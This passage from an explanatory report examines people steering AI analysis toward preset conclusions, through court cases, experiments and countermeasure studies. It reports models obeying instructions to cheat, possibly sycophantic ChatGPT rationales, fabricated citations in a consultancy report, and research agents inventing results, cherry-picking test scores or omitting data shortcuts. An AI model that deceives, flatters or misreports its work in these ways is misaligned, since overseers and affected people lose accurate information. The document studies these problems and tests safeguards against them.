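The label on the AI article in the British experiment, "Generated by ChatGPT", could therefore also mislead in a memo. It accurately identifies what wrote the text, but it suggests that the conclusion did not come from the sender.

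### Whether AI takes the blame

A director who doesn't believe the analysis at all may still want it on file to show the auditors if the closure goes wrong. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, fear of blame was enough to change a decision-maker's choice.

Albright found some sign of this in Kentucky bail decisions, where judges see a recommendation based on an algorithm's risk score. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely. She argues that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if a released defendant does something terrible. But some judges may have believed the recommendation, and decisions alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

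Using an algorithm may not protect decision-makers from blame. In survey experiments with three representative American samples, people did not blame a judge less for a decision that agreed with an algorithm, or more for one that went against it. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* similarly reports that 2,483 people in the Netherlands did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. The childcare benefits scandal may have made the Dutch less forgiving of algorithms than people elsewhere.

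People blame both machines and the humans behind them. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who thought an AI system's decision was more harmful put more blame on everyone involved. The correlation between perceived harm and blame was weakest for the AI (0.20), stronger for its user (0.35) and strongest for its developer (0.49). Here, the official is the user and the company that made the chatbot is the developer.

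An AI may also be a poor scapegoat because nobody can punish it. In research on business forecasting, managers preferred to share responsibility with human advisers, whom others could blame, rather than with an algorithm, unless they saw the algorithm as socially competent. Chatbots converse much better than forecasting software, so managers may be more willing to share responsibility with a chatbot.

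For the memo to work, the director only has to expect some protection from it when he decides. If the public later blames him anyway, the programme will already have closed. The surveys also asked members of the public about invented cases, but he may be thinking of an auditor or a minister who mainly wants to see that he followed a procedure. An analysis in the file could satisfy that person even if it persuaded nobody.

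### Leaving the dishonest part to the machine

People also want to avoid blaming themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people feel less guilty about cheating when they hand the task to a machine. It used a standard test of honesty in which participants roll a die in private and get one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on up to six cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a 6 earns 60.

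In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. They gave the machine its instructions in one of three ways:

| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| The machine, following rules that gave the number to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| The machine, trained on one of three example datasets, from honest to always reporting 6 | 50% |
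| The machine, given a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

To cheat with rules, a participant has to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6". With the dial, they only have to turn it towards profit, and the machine generates the false reports. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages were nearly the same among those who did. The dial is comfortable to use because it is vague, but this also makes it harder to know what people meant by their setting. Some may not have thought of it as a request to lie.

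Asking a chatbot for "the main weaknesses of this programme" resembles turning the dial, because the official names a goal and lets the chatbot decide which facts to omit. She might be unwilling to cross out the reading scores herself, yet never notice that they are missing from a memo she asked for.

The results for written instructions are less alarming. Of 390 people who wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, while independent raters put the share at 40 per cent. People asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked machines. In a second version of the experiment, in which people could under-report income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross, they told machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and humans 85.0 per cent. The temptation to cheat seems to come mostly from delegating in vague terms, which people can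 also do with a human assistant.

Humans and machines differed far more in whether they obeyed. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent. Across the die-roll and tax experiments, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests, although refusing cost them money. Newer models have replaced all four and may behave differently. Refusing to report a false number is also easier than refusing to write a one-sided memo, so a junior analyst might not hold out against the official for long, but might at least ask why the reading scores were missing.

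### Choosing an output for somebody else

Köbis and colleagues also ran a supplementary study in which people picked an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls, instead of giving it instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. An official makes a similar choice when she keeps the chatbot or prompt that gives her the answers she wants. But nobody in the study had the director's role of deciding whether to believe the reports.

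None of the experiments described here had one person select AI outputs and another judge the selection. A researcher could test this using programme files for which the right answer is known. Presenters would earn a bonus if their reader recommended closing the programme, and could run a chatbot as often as they liked before choosing one output to send. Readers would earn a bonus for being right. Some readers would see the text labelled as the presenter's own view, some as an AI analysis, and some as an AI analysis with the number of runs stated. The researcher would ask readers how sure they were that the programme was failing and whether they thought the analysis was independent of the presenter, then reveal the right answer and ask whom they blamed for any mistake.

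Combining the results of separate experiments on presenters and readers wouldn't answer the same question. A presenter who expects a sceptical reader may reject the most extreme output and send one that looks balanced but still recommends closure. A reader who has learned to distrust extreme outputs would then accept it.

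## Records of real use: grant terminations, police reports, consultancy reports and public fact-checks

When people use AI analysis at work, outsiders rarely learn which prompts they wrote or which answers they ignored. A lawsuit over humanities grants in the United States is an exception, because the court obtained the prompt, the answers, the spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the people involved.

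### How DOGE reviewed the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds historical research, archives, museums and similar work. Over a few days in early April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. People from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that year, ran the terminations. A federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, later described how they did it in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

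Outside experts and staff review each grant application, a council of private citizens makes a recommendation, and the agency's chair decides. The agency had almost never terminated a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of terminations, and the examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

In January 2025, the president ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". NEH staff went through every grant made since January 2021 and rated its connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A". On 12 March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before that year.

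Fox had already begun his own review. He had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", which he called "Detection Codes", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He later admitted these labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still unspent, and suggested the government could presumably recover the money. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate".

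### The prompt

Fox then turned to the 1,162 grants that staff had rated N/A, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), which gives the case of the scholarly associations and writers who sued. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He testified that he wanted to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI.

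Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He didn't give it the applications or the expert reviews, which he and Cavanaugh hadn't read. Most work in the humanities concerns some group of people and their culture, so it can easily be said to "relate at all" to DEI. Asking "Is the main purpose of this project to promote DEI?" would presumably have produced fewer yeses.

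The required answer format made things worse. When a prompt requires the verdict first, the model then writes an explanation to fit it, unless it has already worked through the question in hidden reasoning. The limit of 120 characters, roughly twenty words, also left no room for doubts or opposing evidence.

Some of the results were absurd. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws, and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also flagged a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments. A whaling museum had described its planned exhibition as "inclusive", and ChatGPT's explanation mentioned that word.

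Other answers were easier to defend. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed, since the film was "focused on a singular race". According to the American Council of Learned Societies, he thought any grant about a particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion counted as DEI. Many of ChatGPT's "yes" answers were correct by that standard, but Fox hadn't given it to ChatGPT, and staff had evidently used a narrower one.

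McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them to please the user. That would be sycophancy. It is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, and the low bar could explain most of the strange answers without it. ChatGPT also sometimes answered no. It flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but not one for veterans and other residents of West Texas, and its explanation for the second answer was that the project "focuses on veterans". Anyone with the spreadsheet could check McMahon's suspicion by resubmitting the descriptions with a neutral question and counting how many answers changed.

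### From the spreadsheet to the letters

Fox pasted ChatGPT's sentences word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale". Where staff had already flagged a grant, the column contained only a note that the NEH had identified DEI involvement. The 1,057 grants marked as DEI in the combined list include the staff's choices as well as ChatGPT's.

Nobody told McDonald that a chatbot had written the sentences, and the American Council of Learned Societies adds that nobody else at the agency knew either. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that the grants rated N/A by staff were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He argued that projects should keep their money wherever the rationale itself showed no DEI component. He had evidently found some of the sentences unconvincing without knowing their source. But he also wrote that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

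About 400 grants remained that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. The American Council of Learned Societies says Fox and Cavanaugh presumed these were wasteful and marked them for termination unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. McDonald and Wolfson could suggest exceptions only for grants about the American Revolution or grants whose termination would look bad, and never for a grant marked as DEI. About 40 grants survived, many of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

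The termination letters carried McDonald's name, typed by DOGE staff, and came from an email address outside the agency's system. The version McMahon reproduces cites the president's agenda and the government's fiscal priorities. It doesn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a grantee could not have known from the letter that either had played a part.

### What the government argued and what the judge decided

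When the grantees sued, the government gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon ordered it to produce more. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald testified. This new evidence revealed the use of ChatGPT. She concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith.

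The government mainly argued that a new administration may change spending priorities, that it needn't subsidise every kind of speech, and that it was cutting waste and rewarding merit. It also said that McDonald had made the final decision. It argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to draw out context from the descriptions and to "inform DEI rationale". Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

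McMahon read the government's brief as blaming ChatGPT for any unlawful sorting of grants, and compared this to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it." The passage she quotes can also be read as the more modest claim that ChatGPT played only a small part. The evidence didn't support that claim either, because the government couldn't name a single grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with a "yes" from ChatGPT.

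She ruled that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. She pointed out that lawyers who file briefs with invented citations could also say that ChatGPT did it, and courts sanction them anyway. In the survey experiments on blame, members of the public were also unwilling to excuse a judge for following an algorithm.

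On 7 May 2026 she decided *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* for the plaintiffs. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing grantees for viewpoints it disliked and for their association with the previous administration. It had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by sorting grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. Finally, she held that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants.

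None of these grounds depended on ChatGPT being wrong. McMahon wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because any grant with the label was marked for termination. The terminations would still have discriminated by viewpoint if the classifier had been perfectly accurate, and they would still have been unlawful for lack of legal authority if Fox had read every application himself. The ruling therefore establishes who is responsible for an AI's classification in this case, but gives little guidance on how good an AI analysis has to be.

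The judge ordered the government to rescind the grant termination letters and barred it from giving them any effect, but she didn't order it to pay the grants immediately. According to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, it was not clear at the time whether the government planned to appeal. A higher court could reject her legal conclusions without changing most of the facts about the spreadsheets, several of which the government admitted.

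Some of these facts are court findings, and others come from the plaintiffs. McMahon decided the case without a trial, which a judge may do only where no important fact is genuinely in dispute. She found that Fox used the prompt without defining DEI, copied the answers, withheld their source from McDonald and, with Cavanaugh, overruled him. The plaintiffs supplied the counts of 1,162 and about 400 grants, and the claim that Fox and Cavanaugh presumed the unflagged ones wasteful. Their lawyers chose what to include, but they cited the spreadsheets and testimony for each point. The judge also found that DOGE had ended grants it hadn't marked as DEI.

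### Was the conclusion there first?

A government is entitled to decide what it wants to fund, and Fox was carrying out a presidential order. Wanting to end DEI grants was a policy, and no analysis could have shown it to be true or false. Whether a particular grant promotes DEI is closer to a question of fact, and here the process was heavily tilted. Each stage rechecked only the grants that the stage before had cleared:

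| Who judged the grant | If the answer was DEI | If it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| NEH staff | Fox marked it as DEI | Fox asked ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT | Fox marked it as DEI | Fox and Cavanaugh looked again |
| Fox and Cavanaugh | | They ended it anyway, unless it fitted the administration's priorities |

A single yes at any stage was enough to condemn a grant, so the process favoured one conclusion without anyone having to rerun a prompt. The hypothetical official in the literacy programme example did the same thing on a smaller scale when she went back for the missing spending figures.

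Fox may also have tried more than one prompt. The fuller version quoted by the American Council of Learned Societies also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Two of the answers in the ruling contain those phrases, so either ChatGPT did not follow the instruction or Fox also used another version. He may have added the instruction simply because he disliked the repetitive style. There is no sign that he changed the wording to get more yeses, and he had little need to, because the prompt already set a low bar for a yes.

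A rough calculation suggests that a yes from ChatGPT was weak evidence that a grant involved DEI. If the 400 unflagged grants were all the ones for which ChatGPT answered no, it answered yes for about 760, or 65 per cent, of the 1,162 grants that staff had judged not to involve DEI. Even if it would have answered yes for every grant that did involve DEI, a yes would be only 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as likely for a DEI grant as for any other. Somebody who thought a grant had a 20 per cent chance of involving DEI should have raised that to about 28 per cent after reading a yes. The figure would be higher if staff had missed many DEI grants, as they had by Fox's broad definition.

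The two men also treated the answers unequally. They accepted a yes as final, however odd the explanation, but a no only moved the grant to another list of candidates for termination. Haste could explain why they accepted odd explanations, since Cavanaugh testified that DOGE wanted to act fast and people in a hurry don't read hundreds of explanations, but it can't explain why they kept considering the other grants for termination. If they had wanted to know which grants involved DEI, the noes would have saved 400 grants. Wolfson testified that the two men had made clear they were after any grant that didn't fit the new priorities, so on his account the answers about DEI were never going to save many grants.

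It's much less clear that ChatGPT made the decision more credible. McDonald didn't know it had been used, and the letters to grantees didn't mention it, so they had no reason to be impressed by a machine's neutrality. The column of rationales may have made it look as though somebody had considered each grant individually, but McDonald read some of the rationales and objected.

McDonald's own name gave the decision cover. McMahon called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf" that made it look as if the lawful official had acted. It still has some effect on how the case is described. An encyclopedia entry, the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities (2026)*, describes McDonald as cancelling the grants on information from subordinates, although the judge found that DOGE had made the decisions over his objections.

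The government made ChatGPT part of its defence only later, and the defence looks improvised. If it had planned to defend itself by pointing to a neutral machine, it would have mentioned ChatGPT in its first 27 documents. The case therefore fits selection pressure and motivated reading well. It fits credibility laundering only loosely, because the process hid where the reasons came from but didn't present them as the findings of a neutral system.

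Most of the 1,400 grants would probably have been terminated even without ChatGPT. Fox already had his keyword list, and DOGE ended nearly all of the grants that ChatGPT had cleared. But a grant that ChatGPT flagged as related to DEI could no longer be saved, since Cavanaugh agreed that nothing related to DEI could go on the list to keep. If about 40 of some 440 unflagged grants survived, and the 760 flagged ones would otherwise have had the same chance, then around 70 grants lost their funding because of ChatGPT's answers. This is a guess based on rounded figures, and it assumes that Fox would not have flagged the same grants by keyword.

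### An agent's report on the use of force

In November 2025, another federal judge, Sara Ellis in Chicago, issued an opinion about immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. A footnote describes body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a report from one brief sentence about the encounter and several images. Ellis wrote that this use of ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports didn't match the footage, the Associated Press reported that month.

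One sentence and a few pictures can't show who moved first, what anybody shouted or what the agent feared. If the narrative covers these things, the model has filled them in with what such reports usually contain. Officers usually write use-of-force reports to explain why force was necessary, so the added details will probably favour the officer. The agent would get much the same text whether he wanted to justify himself or only to finish his paperwork.

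It is therefore hard to tell from the footnote whether motive played any part. The agent had an interest in how the report read, but nothing in the judge's description suggests that he asked for a favourable version. Ellis also described the link between ChatGPT and the inaccurate reports only as a possibility, and she had other reasons to distrust the agents' accounts. Officers wrote self-serving reports long before chatbots existed. But with ChatGPT, an officer can sign a detailed account without having to recall the details, so he may not notice that he doesn't remember them.

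As with the grants, the tool's reputation added no credibility here. People trust a use-of-force report because the officer was there, and they would trust it less if it opened by crediting ChatGPT. Ellis knew about the use of ChatGPT only because a camera recorded it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars for a report of more than 200 pages. The report, published by the department in July 2025, reviewed a computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, then noticed that it cited a nonexistent book under a colleague's name. He also found other sources that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

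In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The Associated Press reported that Deloitte didn't say whether AI had caused the errors. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed.

Carelessness explains most of this. An invented book title doesn't favour anyone, and a consultant trying to steer the result would gain nothing from a source that any specialist could expose. The report also criticised the client's system, which counts against the most obvious motive, pleasing the client. According to The Guardian, it found defects in the software and a lack of traceability between the system's rules and the law behind them, and described the system as resting on punitive assumptions about jobseekers.

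Rudge told The Guardian that where the first version had one invented reference, the corrected version often had several real ones. He took this as a sign that the original claims hadn't rested on any particular source. If he is right, the consultants or the model wrote the claims first and attached citations afterwards. The department said the recommendations still stood, which is consistent with this, since removing the false sources would have weakened any recommendation that depended on them.

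The recommendations may still have been right. The consultants presumably examined the computer system, and their main findings may have come from that, with the academic references added for appearance. But a reader of the first version would have thought that scholars and a judge supported some statements for which nobody had looked up any support. An author can reach a conclusion before finding evidence for it even without wanting it to be true, and a tool that produces plausible references on request makes this easy.

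### Asking Grok to settle an argument

In these three cases the presenter used AI without telling the audience. On the social network X, people use it openly. A user who doubts a post can tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and ask whether the post is true. Everybody can see the question and the answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, has run a similar account.

In *@Grok is this true?* (2025), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand examined about 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests made to Grok and Perplexity from February to September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. But both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

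The first finding suggests that people choose the bot they expect to agree with them, though they may have picked the one they had heard of or the one whose owner they liked. The second finding makes it less likely that Grok was simply flattering its users, since they were mostly Republican and received many unfavourable verdicts on posts from their own side. It doesn't show that Republicans post more falsehoods, because users choose which posts to check and may choose differently for each party.

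To learn whether people use the bots to win arguments, a researcher would need to know whose posts each user asks about. If Democrats and Republicans mostly ask about each other's posts, the requests are probably challenges more often than honest questions. Seeing what users do next would help even more. Somebody who shares the verdict when it supports them, but rephrases the question or drops the subject when it doesn't, is selecting evidence. The original exchange stays public, but few readers would go looking for the answers nobody shared.

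When two AI fact-checking bots rated the same post, they agreed only about half of the time, and in about 14 per cent of cases one rated it true and the other false. Two people on opposite sides of such a claim could each quote an AI fact-check in their favour. A single bot can also give both answers. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked at about 130,000 posts in which Grok discussed the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. When users asked about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport, Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

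The audience doesn't necessarily see the bot as neutral either. In a survey experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from the bots shifted people's beliefs. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Many people probably think Grok has a stake because its owner is famous and very political. A verdict from Grok may therefore be most persuasive to people who were already inclined to agree with it.

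### How common this is

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often people bend AI analysis towards a conclusion. The grant case came to light because the grantees had lawyers and a judge insisted on seeing the documents. The agent happened to be wearing a camera, and someone who read the Deloitte report closely happened to have a colleague cited in it. Nobody knows what share of such cases becomes public. If it is one in ten, there are a few dozen cases, and if it is one in ten thousand, there are tens of thousands.

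The cases that become public are also probably cruder than typical misuse, because outsiders can easily spot invented references or a sentence connecting Dutch colonial architecture with DEI. If an official asks a slanted question, gets a fluent and accurate list of weaknesses and attaches it to a memo, outsiders have no error to find. The known cases may therefore make it seem that checking for errors would be enough to stop misuse.

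A court can examine only the records that people kept. In the grant case, the plaintiffs asked for sanctions over Signal messages and other communications that they said McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had failed to preserve. Fox's prompt survived largely because he had put it in a spreadsheet. If he had typed his questions into a chat window and deleted the conversation, the column of rationales would have looked like a person's hurried work.

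## Tests of countermeasures

Judge McMahon could reconstruct the grant terminations largely because Fox had put his prompt in a spreadsheet. Rather than rely on such luck, a department can introduce safeguards before an official runs an analysis, during the run, after it, or when somebody reads the result. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, but mostly on models and datasets, and seldom on people with a reason to evade them.

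### Registering the question in advance

Preregistration protects a study because the scientist commits to a plan before the data exist. It can't protect an analysis run on a chatbot that is already available, because an official could try forty prompts, register the one that best supports her view, and then run it again as her study.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preregistering an analysis to run on a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher first tests the procedure on current models. She then registers the prompt, the settings, the decision rule and a list of eligible model families, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for someone who registered on a random day would have been about ten days.

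Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. The true share of AI reviews was zero, because public chatbots didn't exist yet. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had given diet advice between the two days, so the correct share of "Day 2" answers was about 50 per cent, but a researcher who claimed to have given advice would hope for a higher share. The team ran 11 configurations, some of them slanted, on 20 models. They counted a "hack" whenever a model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI or picked Day 2 at least 53 per cent of the time.

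Configurations that had hacked one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73 per cent overall. Thomas and colleagues followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The 73 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the diary task, about 24 per cent of all usable combinations of model and configuration counted as hacks, and a configuration that had hacked one model hacked the next 27 per cent of the time. Finding a hack therefore gave the researcher hardly any advantage on the next model, which is the purpose of the protocol. But the small difference also suggests that many of the hacks were flukes. Only 2 of the 44 hacks reached 59 per cent, the level at which a result from 100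 answers would be statistically significant. In the review task, the baseline was about 12 per cent and the carry-over rate was 26 per cent, so a configuration that had misled one model was about twice as likely as a typical one to mislead the next.

The protocol also must not hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that Day 2 really was lower more often, the next model found the effect about as reliably as the original model did on a fresh sample.

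Waiting for better models without registering would not be enough, since four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that hacked them. A researcher can try to beat the protocol by registering the configuration that scored highest on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often in the past, but these choices still failed at least 60 per cent of the time. She could also register many plans and report only one, which registries make harder by blocking near-duplicates or publishing every plan after a delay.

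The plan must also contain a rule for discarding a model, or she can dismiss an unwelcome answer as a malfunction. Thomas and colleagues discarded any model that gave unusable output more than half the time. The tests of data-analysis agents showed that a written rule does little unless somebody checks that the conclusion complies with it.

The main limitation of registration is that it also locks in slanted questions. If the official registers "What are the main weaknesses of this programme?", every future model that is asked it will list weaknesses.

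### Taking the opinion out of the question

In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether rewording prompts reduces sycophancy. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no agreed answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements, from a plain claim to "I am convinced that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all 440 prompts, and two AI graders scored each response for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

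Sycophancy was mild overall, with a median score of 1. Responses to statements scored higher than responses to questions, which scored close to zero. The study calculated the difference as 24 percentage points. Scores for responses to statements also rose with the user's certainty.

Dubois and colleagues then compared three ways of handling a user's statement. The table gives their estimates, converted into odds relative to a similar prompt that left the statement unchanged.

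| What happens to the user's statement | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| The model gets an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic" | Divided by about 1.9 |
| The model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers it | Divided by about 2.6 |
| A separate model rewrites it, and the answering model gets only the question | Divided by about 5.4 |

Replacing "I believe" with "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction did.

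Part of this result follows from the definition of sycophancy. The graders looked for excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences, which an answer can hardly show when the user hasn't given an opinion. The study also used topics without right answers, so it can't show whether rewording makes an analysis more accurate. It does show that hiding an opinion from a model reduces sycophancy more than telling the model to ignore it.

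In its summary of the research, the UK AI Security Institute advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of stating that they believe X. Asking a question won't help much if the user still states the opinion alongside it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, and allowed them to answer only yes or no. The models said yes to questions such as "Is Luna the better choice?" 48 per cent of the time. When the user first stated a preference, as in "I've settled on Luna", the rate rose by an average of 24 percentage points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

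Parikh asked about both options in every pair, and at most one can be the better choice. But if the models answer yes about 72 per cent of the time, they must answer yes to both options in at least 44 per cent of pairs. A user who had settled on Luna and another who had settled on Willow could then both hear that they had chosen better. Half of the choices were matters of taste and half were weightier, such as choices between job offers. A model allowed more than one word might hedge, however.

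Wording also affected the answers when the question stated no opinion. The models answered yes 31 per cent of the time when the question named both options, and 71 per cent of the time when it was "Should I go with Luna?". The official could defend both "Is the programme failing?" and "Should we close the programme?" as neutral, but get different answers to them.

She can check for this by asking the question both ways, in separate conversations. If the chatbot agrees that the programme is failing and also agrees that it is working, neither answer means much. This takes one extra run and no expertise. But it doesn't help the director if she sends him only one answer. She may also fail to ask the question that matters, such as whether another programme would teach more people for the same money.

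### Models that push back

Developers can also train models to agree less. Anthropic roughly halved sycophancy in its own test by training on invented relationship conversations. Many newer models also resist some leading questions. In Parikh's study, older models tended to answer yes more often to "Luna is the better choice, right?" than to the plain question, while newer models tended to answer yes less often. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of yes answers was 42 points lower for the leading question.

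The models seem to react to the wording of a question rather than the pressure behind it. Claude Fable 5 said yes 32 points less often when the user ended with "right?" and 14 points more often with "maybe?". Every model that clearly resisted "right?" still agreed at least as often as usual when the user stated a preference outright, so a developer who tested only for "right?" would wrongly think the problem was solved.

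An official who wants the programme closed could exploit a model's tendency to answer no to questions that seek agreement. She could ask it, "The classes are working, right?" The transcript would then appear to show the model disagreeing with a supporter of the programme.

Some training makes models more sycophantic. Parikh also tested four families of open models whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. In one, OLMo 3.1 32B, a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers increased the effect of a stated preference from 19 points to 42. This result fits the view that training on preferences between answers is a major cause of sycophancy, though it comes from only one model. Users who dislike being contradicted can also switch to another chatbot.

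### Complete logs

A complete log of a run lets a reviewer see the results that were left out of the report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much this helps with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that plan a machine-learning project, run the experiments and write the paper.

These programs can select results without encouragement from a user. Researchers in machine learning hold back some "test" data for a single final check, because choosing a method by its test score makes the score misleadingly high. Luo and colleagues gave each program five finished candidates to choose from. They swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst results during development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. For Agent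 Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

To test the value of logs, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without, and asked an AI auditor to detect it. With only the paper, the auditor was right 51.4 per cent of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74 per cent of the time. For selective reporting, the share of flawed projects it caught rose from 32 to 67 per cent, while the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged barely changed, from 25 to 27 per cent.

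That is a large improvement, but a flag is still weak evidence where selective reporting is rare. If 10 projects in 100 involve selective reporting, the auditor will flag about 7 of them and 24 of the other 90, so only 22 per cent of the flagged projects will have the problem. A department could use the auditor to decide which files a person should read, but not to accuse anyone. Luo and colleagues also planted the evidence for some of the other flaws in the code and logs, and an auditor may find planted flaws easier to spot than natural ones.

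Reviewers can also use logs to detect results that didn't come from analysing the data. In pilot runs for their study of data-analysis agents, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents wrote confident reports with made-up results, and others recalled published findings without analysing the data. A reviewer can catch this only by checking that each reported number came from a calculation.

A developer could train an agent to list its own failed analyses, so that nobody would have to read the log. This calls for some caution, because the two research programs sometimes used only part of the data, or generated artificial data, and left this out of the paper. A list from the agent is therefore a poor substitute for a record that separate software keeps automatically.

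Neither kind of record covers what happens outside the system. The official can try her prompts at home on her own account, then run the best one once at work, where the system logs it.

### Reporting every run

The simplest countermeasure after the run is to attach every output. If the official has one "yes" and four "no"s, the director can count them. But the official can pad the list by running a favourable prompt twenty times, because those outputs will mostly agree with each other.

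A multiverse analysis is harder to pad because it varies the analytic choices. The analyst runs many defensible specifications and reports all the results, usually in a chart ordered from the lowest estimate to the highest. Bertran and colleagues argue that every AI-generated analysis should come with one, along with the exact prompts. They also used AI agents to check how much room a published method leaves for choice. They gave the agents the written method of one human team from the study of football referees and let them fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated choices made little difference in that case. A wide spread would have meant that the written method did not determine the result.

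Thomas and colleagues object that a multiverse analysis offers no protection when the analyst chooses what goes into it. An official could run fifty specifications, see which choices produce awkward results, drop the twenty specifications that use them, and present the other thirty as a robustness check. The director needs a set of analyses that the official didn't choose, and a way to compare her result with them.

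### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for this purpose. Let t₀ be the reported result and let Π be the collection of defensible analyses, with the chance that an analyst would choose each one. T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from Π, using the same data. Then

m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

The formula takes the share of analyses at or below the reported result and the share at or above it, and doubles the smaller. The doubling accounts for the possibility of an equally extreme result in the other direction.

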